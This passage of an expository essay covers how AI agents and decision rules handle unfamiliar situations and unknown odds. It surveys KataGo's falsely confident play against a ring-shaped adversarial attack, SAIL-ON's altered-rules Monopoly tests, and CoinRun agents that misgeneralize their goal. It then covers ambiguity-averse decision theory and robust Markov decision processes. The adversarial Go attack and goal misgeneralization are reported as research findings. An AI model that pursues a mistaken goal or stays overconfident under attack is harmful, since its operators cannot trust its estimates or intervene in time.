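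The Go results are therefore better evidence about distribution shift than about ambiguity. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is a cause, because a program that plays only against itself may learn a way of judging groups that works in its own games but fails on ring-shaped groups. Limited search also contributes, since KataGo judged the decisive positions more accurately when it searched more.

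KataGo still mishandled the situation in two of the relevant senses. Its worst-case loss was very large, and it was falsely confident. An estimate of 99 per cent may have been about right for similar-looking positions in self-play, but anyone relying on it in these games would have had no reason to step in until it was too late.

A more cautious decision rule would not have helped by itself. Maxmin expected utility, for example, protects an agent only if one of its priors allows for the bad outcome, and KataGo's network gave a single estimate that put the probability of that outcome near zero. The program first needed some sign that the estimate was unreliable. Disagreement among several separately trained networks can provide one, but people have also used the ring attack against Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and other strong Go programs, so several networks might all have made the same mistake.

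### Monopoly with altered rules

Only the opponent changed in the KataGo case, but SAIL-ON, a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, changed the game itself. Its test games included Monopoly, Science Birds (a clone of *Angry Birds*) and Polycraft (a modification of *Minecraft*). *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (Kejriwal and Thomas, 2025) describes the Monopoly tests as they stood in 2020.

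The organisers kept the teams building the agents apart from the people inventing the changes. Each agent played a series of Monopoly games against three opponents with fixed strategies. A series might have 40 games, for example, with ordinary rules for the first nine and the same change in every game from the tenth onwards. The teams did not know when the change would come or what it would be, and the agent could not stop to retrain. The organisers had a library of about 45 to 50 changes and ran several series for each, because luck matters so much in Monopoly.

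They scored three things:

- how far the agent's share of wins changed after the alteration;
- its share of wins near the end of the series, when it had had time to adjust;
- whether, and how soon, it signalled that something had changed.

Small changes to a game can matter a lot. In the standard American version of Monopoly, Boardwalk and Park Place form one colour group, and a player must own both before building on either. Changing only Boardwalk to lime green would let its owner build there without owning Park Place, while changing both to lime green would make no important difference. Adding a third die would make it impossible to move from Park Place to Boardwalk, two spaces ahead, in a single turn, because the lowest possible roll would be three.

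Kejriwal and Thomas give no scores for the outside teams, but they report what happened to their own demonstration agents, none of which could adapt during play. Two followed hand-written strategies, and another had learned some of its decisions by reinforcement learning. When every property except Boardwalk and Park Place turned green, two players often ended up owning one each of that pair. Both tried to trade for the other's property, but neither would give up its own. They stayed solvent by collecting 200 dollars on every trip round the board, so the game could go on forever.

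This was a failure to respond to a visible change. The simulator's record showed the new colours, and nobody needed to estimate any odds to see that the old approach to trading had stopped working. *Detecting and Adapting to Novelty in Games* (2021) describes a similar hypothetical case, in which the prices of half the properties rise to between five and ten times their old level. An agent that kept buying as before would soon go bankrupt, even though the new prices were visible.

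Some of the changes do involve unknown odds, at least for a while. Suppose one die starts to land on six a quarter of the time. After 60 rolls it will have shown about 15 sixes, where a fair die would average 10. A fair die shows at least that many about one time in 15, so the agent still can't be sure the die has changed. After 600 rolls it will have shown about 150 sixes, where a fair die would average 100, and luck is no longer a plausible explanation. The agent can then estimate the new odds well and plan with them as usual.

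A score based on wins near the end of the series mostly rewards agents for getting through this first stage quickly, and gives little information about how well they chose while the odds were still unclear. SAIL-ON also tested agents that were not trained on rewards. Two of the first three teams in the Monopoly tests used methods such as probabilistic reasoning and planning instead of reinforcement learning.

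*When Actions Disappear* (2026) tests self-play agents more directly, with an adversary that learns which of their moves to remove. In Leduc poker, a six-card version of the game, a normally trained agent lost 0.58 when the moves were missing only at test time. Agents lost more when they kept training with moves missing (2.65) or trained from scratch without those moves (2.71). Practice with randomly missing moves helped only a little. One simple version reduced a loss of 2.45 to 1.82, but agents trained with a set of persistent random removals still lost 2.64. This suggests much of the damage came from the adversary's choice of which moves to remove.

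A poker player who can no longer make certain moves is in a worse position however well they play, so the agents' losses alone don't establish the long-run adaptation failure that the paper describes. The relevant measure is regret, which compares an agent's result with the best result still available. An agent trained from scratch under the new restrictions lost heavily even though it had no old habits to unlearn, so its loss may largely reflect how bad the position was.

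### A skilled agent with the wrong goal

An agent can also keep its skill after a shift but use it for the wrong purpose. The standard example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and jumps over obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, then put the coin in random places. The agents still dodged the obstacles competently, but often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

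During training, "get the coin" and "get to the end" had always earned the same reward, so the agent's experience could not determine which one the designers wanted. This is ambiguity about the goal rather than about the odds of an outcome. The agent acted on one reading and showed no sign of having considered the other. If it had allowed for both, it could have made a short detour to collect the coin and then continued to the end.

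During the test, the agent could see the coin on the screen, so it had the information it needed about the level. But it had never trained on a level where the two goals required different actions. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in even a small share of the training levels made the mistake much less common. CoinRun therefore shows an unnoticed distribution shift that caused a large loss by the designers' standard. It also shows that more varied training can easily fix such a problem once someone has thought of it.

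### Games that come without instructions

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive games with no stated rules. Players have to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026), people could solve every game, while the leading AI models scored below 1 per cent.

Eight months later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup and 100 per cent on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent on the standard setup, according to his *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). Changing the setup raised GPT-6.2 Astra's score by almost 30 points, so some of its failures on the standard setup came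 more from how it was connected to the games than from an inability to work out their rules.

These results make it hard to argue that AI agents in general cannot cope without known rules. But they come from general-purpose models with very broad training, whereas KataGo learned a single game. The task also differs, because an ARC-AGI-3 game has definite rules that a player can discover by exploring. The games with unreliable rules that Samothrakis and colleagues proposed would be harder, because the agent would not know which games are possible.

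Exploring a game of this kind is also usually low-risk. An agent can press a button to see what it does, and a bad press usually wastes only one turn. High scores are good evidence that the agent can learn unknown rules, but they don't show how it would choose if its first mistake did lasting damage, or if no amount of exploration could settle the odds.

### Driving in another country

In driving, the first mistake can do lasting damage. Driving systems were already closer to handling a change of country in January 2025 than Lehman and colleagues suggested when they doubted that a system trained only on American roads could cope in Britain with no further training. That year, the London company Wayve reported that its system, trained mainly on British roads, had adapted to American ones with about 500 hours of local driving data.

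Wayve's result does not quite refute Lehman and colleagues, because the system still needed some local data, though only five hundred hours. It does suggest that a system can carry over most of what it has learned and needs only a modest correction to drive on the other side of the road. A company that can collect local data before it opens to passengers has no commercial need to pass the stricter test of driving without any.

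Moving between countries is mostly a distribution shift. The British rules of the road are published, and a company can count how often British drivers make a given manoeuvre at a roundabout. Lehman and colleagues' other examples are closer to their real concern. In one, traffic lights are lying in the back of a trailer, and a driving system may treat them as working signals. They ask that an agent in an unforeseeable situation should succeed or "at least fail gracefully". A car that slowed down and called for help behind the trailer would meet that standard even if it never worked out what the lights were. KataGo would not meet it, because it still put its chance of winning above 99 per cent one move before its ring of stones was captured.

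## Rules for choosing when the odds are unknown

A self-driving car behind a trailer full of traffic lights has to act, even if its software has correctly flagged the scene as unfamiliar. Economists and statisticians have been designing decision rules for such situations since about 1950. Most of these rules start from a set of priors and differ in how they use that set to choose an action.

One example is enough to compare the rules. One urn is known to hold 50 red and 50 black balls, so a bet that pays 100 dollars on red wins with probability 0.5. If each dollar is worth one unit of utility, this bet has an expected utility of 50. The same bet is available on a second urn, but the chooser knows only that the chance of drawing red is between 0.3 and 0.7.

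| Rule | Value of betting on red in the unknown urn | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, uniform prior | 50 | Indifferent |
| Maxmin expected utility | 30 | Counted urn |
| Alpha-maxmin, weight 0.6 on the worst case | 46 | Counted urn |
| Smooth model, square-root function | 47.9 | Counted urn |
| Multiplier preferences, θ = 200 | 43.8 | Counted urn |
| Minimax regret | No single value | Tie, or the counted urn if black is also on offer |
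| Bewley's rule | Anything from 30 to 70 | Keep whichever bet she already holds |

An expected-utility chooser uses one prior over the possible chances of red. A uniform prior makes the average chance 0.5, so she is indifferent between the urns. No prior would make her prefer the counted urn for both colours.

### Planning for the worst

Maxmin expected utility gives an option f the value

V(f) = min over P in C of E_P[u(f)],

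where C is the set of priors and E_P[u(f)] is the expected utility of f under the prior P. The lowest possible chance of red is 0.3, so the bet on red is worth 30. The lowest possible chance of black is also 0.3, so a bet on black is worth 30 too. The chooser prefers the counted urn for either colour, which is Ellsberg's pattern. She can do this without contradiction because she judges each bet by a different prior.

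The idea came from statistics, where Abraham Wald recommended in 1950 that an experimenter with no prior distribution prepare for the worst case. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, then listed conditions on a person's choices under which she acts as if she were following this rule, as Savage had done for expected utility. The article was published in a journal in 1989 and became the standard reference.

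Gilboa and Schmeidler's two main conditions concern mixtures of options. Expected utility requires someone who prefers f to g to keep that preference when each is mixed with any third option h. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when h is unambiguous, because mixing ambiguous options can provide a hedge. Someone may be indifferent between betting on red and betting on black in the unknown urn, yet half a bet on each pays 50 dollars for certain, which she may prefer to either bet. Their other condition is that a mixture of two equally good options is never worse than either one. Together with ordinary requirements such as a complete and consistent ranking, these conditions hold exactly when the person maximises her lowest expected utility over some set of priors.

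The maxmin rule can be drastic, though its conditions look mild. The maxmin chooser would trade her bet on the unknown urn for a bet on an urn known to hold 31 winning balls in 100, even though the unknown urn might give her a 70 per cent chance. Gilboa and Marinacci (2011), in *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm*, acknowledge that this can look "almost paranoid", but reply that C need not contain everything the evidence allows. The theorem establishes only that some set describes a person's choices, so someone whose evidence permits any chance from 0.3 to 0.7 may act as if the range were 0.4 to 0.6, and then she values the bet at 40.

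### Giving the better cases some weight

A simple way to soften the rule is to count the best case as well. Alpha-maxmin uses

V(f) = α × (lowest expected utility) + (1 − α) × (highest expected utility).

Leonid Hurwicz proposed weighing the best and worst cases this way in 1951, and Jean-Yves Jaffray later combined the idea with sets of priors. With α = 0.6, the unknown bet is worth 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 70 = 46. With α = 0.5, it is worth 50, the same as the counted bet, and with a smaller α the chooser prefers the unknown urn.

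α is hard to interpret. A weight of 0.7 on the worst case and a range of 0.4 to 0.6 also gives 46, and so does pure maxmin with a range of 0.46 to 0.54. Someone watching her bet on this urn could not tell whether she is a moderate pessimist who knows very little or an extreme pessimist who knows a lot. Gilboa and Marinacci report that theorists have found the rule surprisingly hard to characterize. One attempt to derive it from conditions on choice turned out to permit only α = 0 or α = 1 when the number of possible states is finite.

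Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, set out to separate what a person knows from how much she minds not knowing. Their formula is

V(f) = E_μ[ φ( E_π[u(f)] ) ].

It works from the inside out:

1. For each candidate set of odds π, calculate the option's expected utility. For the unknown urn this gives 30 if the chance of red is 0.3 and 70 if it is 0.7.
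2. Apply the function φ to each result. With a square root, 30 becomes 5.48 and 70 becomes 8.37.
3. Average these using μ, the chooser's own weights on the candidates. With equal weight on 0.3 and 0.7, the average is 6.92.
4. To get back to dollars, undo the square root. 6.92 squared is about 47.9.

The weights μ represent the chooser's information, and the shape of φ represents her attitude to unknown odds. If φ is a straight line, the rule is ordinary expected utility. If φ flattens out as it rises, like a square root, a good surprise about the odds adds less than a bad one takes away, so she dislikes options whose expected utility depends heavily on which odds are right. If her information changes so that she spreads her weight evenly over the whole range from 0.3 to 0.7, the bet is worth 49.3, because most of the candidate probabilities are now closer to one half.

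Maxmin is also an extreme case of the model. Klibanoff and colleagues show that φ(x) = −(1/α)e^(−αx) represents constant ambiguity aversion of strength α (a different α from the one above). With weights on 0.3 and 0.7 only, the unknown bet is worth about 48 at α = 0.01, 36.8 at α = 0.1 and 30.7 at α = 1. As α grows, the bet's worth approaches 30, which is its maxmin value.

A Bayes-optimal agent trained in a simulator has a linear φ, and its training distribution supplies weights that could serve as μ. Making φ concave would make the agent ambiguity-averse without changing its beliefs, which makes this model convenient for engineers. But under real ambiguity the evidence doesn't supply the weights, so someone has to. Gilboa and Marinacci count this as the model's main disadvantage. *Model and Predictive Uncertainty* (Denti and Pomatto, 2022) gives the model a later foundation and studies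 a case where the weights are easier to interpret, in which the chooser believes that enough data would reveal the true odds. That assumption fits an urn she can sample repeatedly much better than a single presidential election.

Another approach keeps the worst case but makes unlikely-looking odds expensive. Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent developed it for macroeconomists who have a model, Q, that they regard as only an approximation. Their multiplier preferences use

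V(f) = min over P of { E_P[u(f)] + θ × R(P‖Q) },

where R(P‖Q), the relative entropy, measures how far the odds P are from Q and is zero when they are the same. The chooser imagines an opponent who picks the odds to hurt her but has to pay for straying from Q. A large θ makes straying costly, so she mostly trusts her model.

Suppose Q gives red a chance of 0.5 and θ is 200. The opponent's most damaging choice is a chance of about 0.38. The bettor's expected winnings are then 37.75 and the penalty adds 6.06, so the bet is worth about 43.8. With θ = 100, the bet is worth 38 and the most damaging chance is 0.27, which is below the range she was given because this rule sets no hard limits on the odds. She must also exempt the counted urn from this treatment. If she doubted its 0.5 in the same way, with θ = 200, a bet on it would also be worth 43.8 and she would be indifferent again.

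Fabio Maccheroni, Massimo Marinacci and Aldo Rustichini showed in 2006 that maxmin and multiplier preferences belong to one family, which they called variational preferences. This family replaces θ × R(P‖Q) with any suitable penalty c(P). In maxmin, the penalty is zero for odds inside the set and infinite for odds outside it. A designer could choose a more gradual penalty, such as one that is zero from 0.4 to 0.6, rises steadily to 5 at 0.3 and 0.7, and is infinite beyond those points. The bet on red is then worth 30 + 5 = 35.

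### Regret and the status quo

Minimax regret, which Savage proposed in 1951, compares each option with the alternatives, whereas all the rules so far value each option on its own. For each possible set of odds, the chooser works out how much worse each option would do than the best one available. She then picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest.

Suppose she can bet only on red. If the unknown urn's chance of red is 0.7, her regret from choosing the counted urn is 70 − 50 = 20. If the chance is 0.3, her regret from choosing the unknown urn is 50 − 30 = 20, so the two options tie. Now let her bet on black from the unknown urn too. The counted urn's largest regret is still 20, but betting on red from the unknown urn now has a largest regret of 40, because when the chance of red is 0.3 she could have bet on black and had 70. Betting on black has the same largest regret, which occurs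 when the chance of red is 0.7, so she chooses the counted urn.

Raising the prize for red in the unknown urn to 102 dollars turns the tie into a reversal. If she can bet only on red, her largest regret is 19.4 for the unknown urn and 21.4 for the counted one, so she bets on the unknown urn. If she can also make the 100-dollar bet on black, she switches to the counted urn, even though she doesn't want the bet on black.

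Under minimax regret, adding an option can change the choice among the existing ones, which many theorists regard as a serious defect. It would be awkward in a machine, because a designer could change the machine's behavior by adding a harmless action. Still, minimax regret avoids maxmin's most extreme caution. Suppose the counted urn has only 31 winning balls and red is the only bet on offer. A maxmin chooser picks the counted urn to gain $1 in the worst case. A minimax-regret chooser picks the unknown urn, because the regret from picking it is at most $1, while the regret from picking the counted urn could be $39.

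Truman Bewley proposed in *Knightian Decision Theory* (1986) that people sometimes cannot rank two options. Under his rule, option f is better than option g only if f has the higher expected utility under every prior in the set. The counted bet is worth 50 and the unknown bet is worth anything from 30 to 70, depending on the prior, so neither is better. Bewley also assumes inertia, meaning that a person keeps what she has unless an alternative is better under every prior.

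If Bewley's chooser holds a ticket for the counted urn, she would therefore want more than 20 dollars to swap it for a ticket for the unknown urn, since she might be giving up 50 dollars for 30. If she held the unknown ticket, she would also want more than 20 dollars to swap, because she might be giving up 70 for 50. A maxmin chooser holding the unknown ticket would instead pay up to 20 dollars to make that swap. Bewley's chooser resists both swaps because she needs a clear reason to move, not because she dislikes ambiguity in itself.

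Bewley's rule leaves the decision open when the priors disagree and there is no status quo. Gilboa and Marinacci describe one way to fill the gap, which is to follow Bewley's rule when the priors agree and maxmin when they don't. They also note that inertia may describe well how organisations behave, though many theorists think it less than rational. Whether inertia is safe depends on what the status quo is. Keeping the status quo is usually fine for a robot that is standing still, but carrying on as before is not the cautious option for a car at motorway speed.

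### Is ambiguity neutrality an error?

These rules would be unnecessary if, as Howard Raiffa argued, there were nothing wrong with valuing the unknown bet at 50. He pointed out that you can turn the unknown urn into an even bet by tossing a coin and betting on red after heads and black after tails.

Suppose someone prefers the counted urn whether she is betting on red or on black. She will then prefer it after either result of the coin flip, when heads means betting on red and tails means betting on black. She should therefore prefer the plan that uses the counted urn, although both plans give her the same chance of winning. Her preferences after the flip are inconsistent with her indifference between the plans.

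A maxmin chooser may value a coin flip between a bet on red and a bet on black at 50, even though she values each bet alone at 30, because the two bets hedge each other. To do this, she must judge the plan as a whole. Once the coin lands heads, she holds only the bet on red, which she values at 30, and she may want to back out.

Gilboa and Marinacci object, more practically, that life rarely offers such symmetry. We can't say that the chance of the planet warming by at least 4 degrees in ten years is one half merely because it either will or won't. The same reasoning would give one half for at least 5 degrees, leaving no chance of warming between 4 and 5 degrees. The hedge also needs someone to offer bets on both sides with the same prize. A doctor deciding whether to give one patient a new drug can't take the other side of the bet to cancel the uncertainty.

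When opposite bets exist, a maxmin chooser can miss a certain gain by considering them one at a time. A LessWrong post by So8res describes a coin whose chance of heads is between 0.4 and 0.6. The post's figures imply that one bet wins 60 cents on heads and loses 50 on tails, and that the other does the reverse. Each has a worst-case expected value of minus 6 cents, so a maxmin chooser rejects each one on its own. She would accept the two together, because they pay 10 cents for certain. Anyone with a single probability for heads would accept at least one of the bets. The maxmin chooser's earnings therefore depend on whether she notices that the bets belong together, which is harder when they arrive weeks apart.

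Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, argue that Ellsberg's choices look reasonable only as long as nobody follows them over time. One of their examples involves money already spent. In Ellsberg's three-colour urn, with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow, it goes like this:

1. Before the draw, the chooser may buy a ticket that pays 100 dollars if the ball is yellow.
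2. She learns whether the ball is yellow.
3. If it isn't, she bets on red or black for 100 dollars.

Suppose she makes a maxmin plan in advance and sticks to it. Without the ticket, betting on red gives her a one-third chance of winning, while betting on black might give her none, so she plans to bet on red. With the ticket, betting on red guarantees her only a one-third chance of winning something, while betting on black gives her a chance of exactly two thirds, because she then wins on all 60 uncounted balls. So she plans to bet on black.

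By the time she bets, though, she knows that the ball isn't yellow, so the ticket is worthless and the money is gone. Her choice between red and black still depends on whether she bought it. Al-Najjar and Weinstein compare this to the mistake of letting sunk costs affect a decision. If she instead reconsiders after the news, she may pay not to hear it, because she can foresee that she would then abandon a plan she likes.

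They also object to calling a set of priors "beliefs". They argue that a person's beliefs should change because she learns facts, not because she bought a ticket or has different tastes. Their critique covers maxmin, the smooth model and the variational family, but expressly excludes Bewley's rule and minimax regret.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein borrow their test of rationality from Gilboa and Schmeidler, who ask whether a person would regret a choice after someone explained it to her. Many of Ellsberg's colleagues had no regrets, and *Is ambiguity aversion a preference?* (Chen, 2024) cites a 1974 experiment by Slovic and Tversky in which 80 per cent of subjects remained ambiguity-averse even after hearing about the paradox. This is some evidence against treating the choices as mistakes. It doesn't fully answer Al-Najjar and Weinstein, because they want people to consider what the choices lead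 to over several steps, which subjects would not learn from hearing about the urns alone.

In reply, *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?* (Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler, 2009) points out that the axioms require a person to have a prior but do not specify which one. If she has no information to base it on, her choice is arbitrary, and the paper argues that admitting this is more rational than pretending otherwise. Gilboa and colleagues see rationality as a compromise between being coherent and being able to justify one's beliefs. A person who invents a prior is coherent but cannot justify her confidence.

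In an example from their survey, Gilboa and Marinacci entered the details of an imaginary couple into five online calculators of heart-disease risk in May 2010. The estimates ranged from 25 to 53 per cent for the husband, John, and from 11 to 27 per cent for his wife, Lisa, although they were based on large amounts of patient data. John could average his five estimates and get 36 per cent, but he would need a reason to give the calculators equal weight. They argue that if he had one, other people should accept it too, and the probability would no longer be merely his own.

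Al-Najjar and Weinstein conceded part of this in their *Rejoinder* (2009), accepting that the Bayesian method does not explain what makes beliefs reasonable or how people should form them. But a set of priors needs to be justified too. If the range for the unknown urn were 0.25 to 0.75, the maxmin value would drop from 30 to 25, while the average under a uniform prior would stay at 50. The maxmin value depends entirely on the edge of the set, which is often the part people have least evidence about.

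Ambiguity neutrality isn't a logical error, and it is easier to keep consistent over a series of decisions than rival rules are. Problems arise when an agent treats an arbitrary prior as knowledge. When the stakes are high, the agent's owner would want to see how the decision changed under other reasonable priors, and the agent can report that without using maxmin to choose.

### Why people avoid the unknown urn

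Al-Najjar and Weinstein think people make Ellsberg's choices because they apply a good habit in the wrong place. Outside the laboratory, the person offering a bet often knows more about it than the person accepting. So8res gives the example of a tennis match in which one player is much better than the other, but you don't know which. If a bookmaker offers you even odds on one of them, Zara, the offer is evidence that she is the weaker player, so declining is sensible even for someone who maximises expected utility.

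Chen tested this by making sure the experimenter knew no more about the unknown odds than the participants did. In 16 sessions in Zurich, 418 people each chose one of two symbols, such as a heart and a smiley face. The choice did not affect their own winnings. For each participant, the winning symbol was the one that most of the others had chosen. Participants could bet on either symbol, or on heads or tails in a fair coin toss, and a winning bet paid 4 euros. In 14 of the 16 sessions, bets on symbols were more popular than bets on the coin.

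Participants had no financial reason to choose carefully in those sessions, so Chen ran five more in which their choice of bet determined what they could win. The symbols the others had chosen became the balls in each participant's urn, and the computer drew one. People again tended to prefer the unknown odds.

These results fit the suspicion theory, but the design may have replaced one advantage with another. In the first set of sessions, people who had chosen a symbol for others were about 48 percentage points more likely to bet on that symbol themselves. They may have assumed that other people thought as they did. Someone who believes that 60 per cent of the room picked the heart expects better odds from betting on it than from a coin toss, and could prefer that bet even if she mildly dislikes ambiguity. Chen accepts this as a possible explanation.

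Other attempts to remove suspicion have had mixed results. Chen cites an experiment by Li, Turmunkh and Wakker (2020), in which fellow participants filled the urn and ambiguity aversion disappeared. In another, by Oechssler and Roomets (2015), balls bounced down a sloping box of nails, which student volunteers had hammered in without knowing what the box was for. Most people were still ambiguity-averse, and the aversion was about as common as when a person chose the contents. Chen suggests the instructions may have encouraged it by saying the aim was to make the contents unpredictable. Suspicion probably explains part of the behaviour, but it is hard to say how much.

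Jabarian and Lazarus (2023), in *A Two-Ball Ellsberg Paradox*, found people avoiding unknown odds that could only help them. The participant draws a ball, puts it back and draws again from the same urn, and wins 3 dollars if the two balls match. If a share p of the balls is red, the chance of a match is

p² + (1 − p)² = ½ + 2(p − ½)².

If two balls are drawn with replacement from an urn of red and blue balls, the chance that their colours match is one half when the colours are equally common, and higher for any other mixture. With 60 red and 40 blue, it is 52 per cent. For a bet on a match, an urn of unknown contents is therefore at least as good as one known to be evenly split, whatever the unknown urn's mixture.

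None of the rules in the table justifies preferring the counted urn here. If p lies between 0.3 and 0.7 and the prize is 100 dollars, the unknown bet is worth between 50 and 58 dollars. Under maxmin it is worth 50 dollars, the same as the counted urn, and under alpha-maxmin with a weight of 0.6 it is worth 53.20 dollars. Minimax regret favors the unknown urn because that bet is never worth less than the counted one.

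Jabarian and Lazarus asked 708 Americans how much money they would accept instead of each bet. About 45 per cent valued the counted two-ball bet more highly than the unknown one. The average values were about 110 cents for the counted bet and 101 for the unknown one. A plain bet with one ball from the counted urn was valued at 118 cents on average, and 55 per cent of people valued it above the unknown two-ball bet.

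Most participants understood that a lopsided urn helps. In a group of 179, 147 gave prices in a sensible order when they learned that the urn held 40 to 60, 60 to 100 or 95 to 100 red balls. Seeing those examples didn't make people like the unknown urn more.

Some of the dislike also seems to have nothing to do with unknown odds. The plain one-ball bet and the counted two-ball bet both win exactly half the time, yet people paid about 8.5 cents more for the plain one. That is half of the 17-cent gap between the plain bet and the unknown two-ball bet. Jabarian and Lazarus also found that people who disliked Ellsberg's unknown urn tended to dislike complicated bets with known odds.

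The experiment could not rule out one misunderstanding. Some people may have thought that the urn's mix could change between draws, so that the first ball could come from a mostly red urn and the second from a mostly blue one. If the share of red balls could range from 0.3 to 0.7, the chance of a match could then be as low as 42 per cent, and a maxmin chooser would have good reason to avoid the unknown urn. The 192 people who also priced a bet on two separate unknown urns gave it almost the same average price as a bet on two draws from one, which is what this mistake would produce.

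Human choices are therefore a poor guide to how an artificial agent should treat ambiguity. An agent that copied them might turn down the two-ball bet because the bet was complicated or because it had misread the rules, and its owner could not tell which from the refusal.

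## Robust Markov decision processes

Maxmin expected utility and its alternatives rank single bets, but a delivery robot acts many times a day, and each action affects what it can do next. A robust Markov decision process (robust MDP) extends worst-case choice to such sequences. It has the states, actions and rewards of an ordinary MDP, but the designer supplies a set of possible transition probabilities, called the uncertainty set, instead of a single list. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return under the least favourable probabilities in the set.

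*Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (Ou and Bi, 2024) dates research on versions of this problem to the 1970s. *Robust dynamic programming* (Iyengar, 2002) and *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (Nilim and El Ghaoui, 2005) independently introduced the modern form. Nilim and El Ghaoui were worried that the best policy can depend heavily on the transition probabilities, which people often estimate badly. Ou and Bi add that the action a planner chooses tends to do worse than estimated, even if the planner's errors are as often too low as too high, because it picks the action with the highest estimate, which is more likely than the others to be too high. In a long task, the same error can do damage at every step.

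### Working backwards from the worst case

Suppose the robot can take a main road, which earns a sure 5, or a short cut, which earns 10 with probability p and costs 20 otherwise. The short cut is worth

10p − 20(1 − p) = 30p − 20.

In the simulator p is 0.95, so the short cut is worth 8.5 and an ordinary planner takes it. If we know only that p is between 0.8 and 0.99, the short cut is worth 4 in the worst case, so the robust robot takes the main road for a sure 5. It does this whenever the lower bound is below 0.833, where 30p − 20 equals 5, regardless of the upper bound.

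For a sequence of trips, the planner needs a value v(s) for each state s, meaning the return it can guarantee from there on. These values satisfy the robust Bellman equation:

v(s) = max over a of min over p in P(s, a) of Σ_s′ p(s′) · [r(s, a, s′) + γ · v(s′)]

P(s, a) is the set of possible probabilities for the next state s′ after action a in state s, r is the reward, and γ is the discount factor. Without the "min", the equation would be the ordinary Bellman equation.

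Robust value iteration solves it by repeated improvement. Let γ be 0.9, and suppose that a failed short cut also puts the robot in the repair shop for one turn, where it earns nothing. Start with a value of 0 for both the depot and the repair shop. After the first round, the depot is worth 5, from the main road, and the repair shop is still worth 0. The second round goes like this:

1. The main road earns 5 and returns the robot to the depot, so it is worth 5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9.5.
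2. A successful short cut is worth 10 + 0.9 × 5 = 14.5, and a failed one is worth −20 + 0.9 × 0 = −20.
3. The least favourable p is 0.8, so the short cut is worth 0.8 × 14.5 − 0.2 × 20 = 7.6.
4. The depot's new value is the larger of 9.5 and 7.6, which is 9.5. The repair shop's new value is 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5.

Further rounds bring the values towards 50 for the depot and 45 for the repair shop. Grand-Clément (2026) proves in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so here that error shrinks by at least a tenth each time. The robot now needs a lower bound of about 0.855 before it will use the short cut, because when it fails it loses a turn as well as 20 points.

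Always taking the main road is worth 50 points whatever p is. Always taking the short cut is worth about 81 if p is 0.95, as in the simulator, but only 34 if p is 0.8, the lowest value the evidence allows. The robust robot therefore takes the main road, which earns about 31 points less than the short cut if the simulator is right, but 16 more if p is 0.8.

### Building the uncertainty set

The range from 0.8 to 0.99 could be estimated from trip records. Suppose the robot has completed the short cut on 19 of 20 attempts. The Wilson interval for p, a common 95 per cent confidence interval, is then about 0.76 to 0.99. For a single trip with no repair shop, the short cut's worst case is 2.9, so the robot takes the main road. After 95 successes in 100 attempts, the interval is 0.89 to 0.98, the worst case is 6.6, and the robot takes the short cut.

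The success rate is 95 per cent in both records, so a planner that used only this estimate would take the short cut either way. The robust planner also responds to the amount of evidence, as Ellsberg thought people do.

When an action has more than two possible results, designers often start from an estimated distribution and include every distribution within some distance ε of it. The distance may be the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities, or the relative entropy used in multiplier preferences. With relative entropy and an estimate of 0.95, setting ε to 0.14 includes values of p as low as 0.8. For the single trip, the robot takes the main road if ε is above about 0.09.

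Using a separate interval for each probability is simpler, but then several probabilities can take their worst values at once, even if the data make that combination very unlikely. Ou and Bi report that early models, which bounded the probabilities with linear constraints, often led to overly cautious policies for similar reasons.

A set built from data can come with a guarantee. In an earlier paper also called *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem use the observed history to build a set that contains the true probabilities with a chosen probability, such as 95 per cent. When it does contain them, the policy's expected return is at least the worst case the planner calculated. That lower bound therefore holds at least 95 per cent of the time over repeated samples of data. The guarantee depends on the true probabilities staying fixed, so it would not apply to a robot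 that collected its data in summer and drove in winter.

### Why the worst case must separate

The robust Bellman equation takes the worst case separately for each state-action pair. This is correct only if the uncertainty set has a property called rectangularity. In an sa-rectangular set, any allowed probabilities for one state-action pair can occur with any allowed probabilities for another. An s-rectangular set requires this independence only between states, so the probabilities for different actions in the same state may depend on each other.

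Suppose the left door leads to a prize with probability p and the right door with probability 1 − p, where p is between 0.3 and 0.7. An s-rectangular set can require the two probabilities to sum to 1. The agent can then guarantee a one-half chance of the prize by tossing a coin to choose a door, just as Raiffa's coin made an even bet out of the unknown urn. In an sa-rectangular set, each door's probability varies independently, so both can be 0.3 and the coin no longer helps.

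Ou and Bi describe the difference between sa-rectangular and s-rectangular sets as a game against nature. With an sa-rectangular set, nature chooses the probabilities after seeing the agent's action. With an s-rectangular set, nature must choose them before seeing the action, which generally leads to less cautious policies.

Either kind of rectangularity makes the problem much easier to solve. For a fixed policy, finding the worst transition probabilities is itself an MDP, in which an imagined opponent chooses the probabilities to minimize the return. Rectangularity lets the opponent choose in one state without restricting its choices in others, just as the agent can when choosing actions. A computer can therefore find the worst probabilities for each state and combine them, and the result is always in the uncertainty set.

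Without rectangularity, even calculating the worst case for a fixed policy is NP-hard, so a fast general method would give fast methods for a large class of problems, including many that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Grand-Clément presents a proof based on the old puzzle of whether a traveller on a network of one-way roads can visit every town exactly once and return home.

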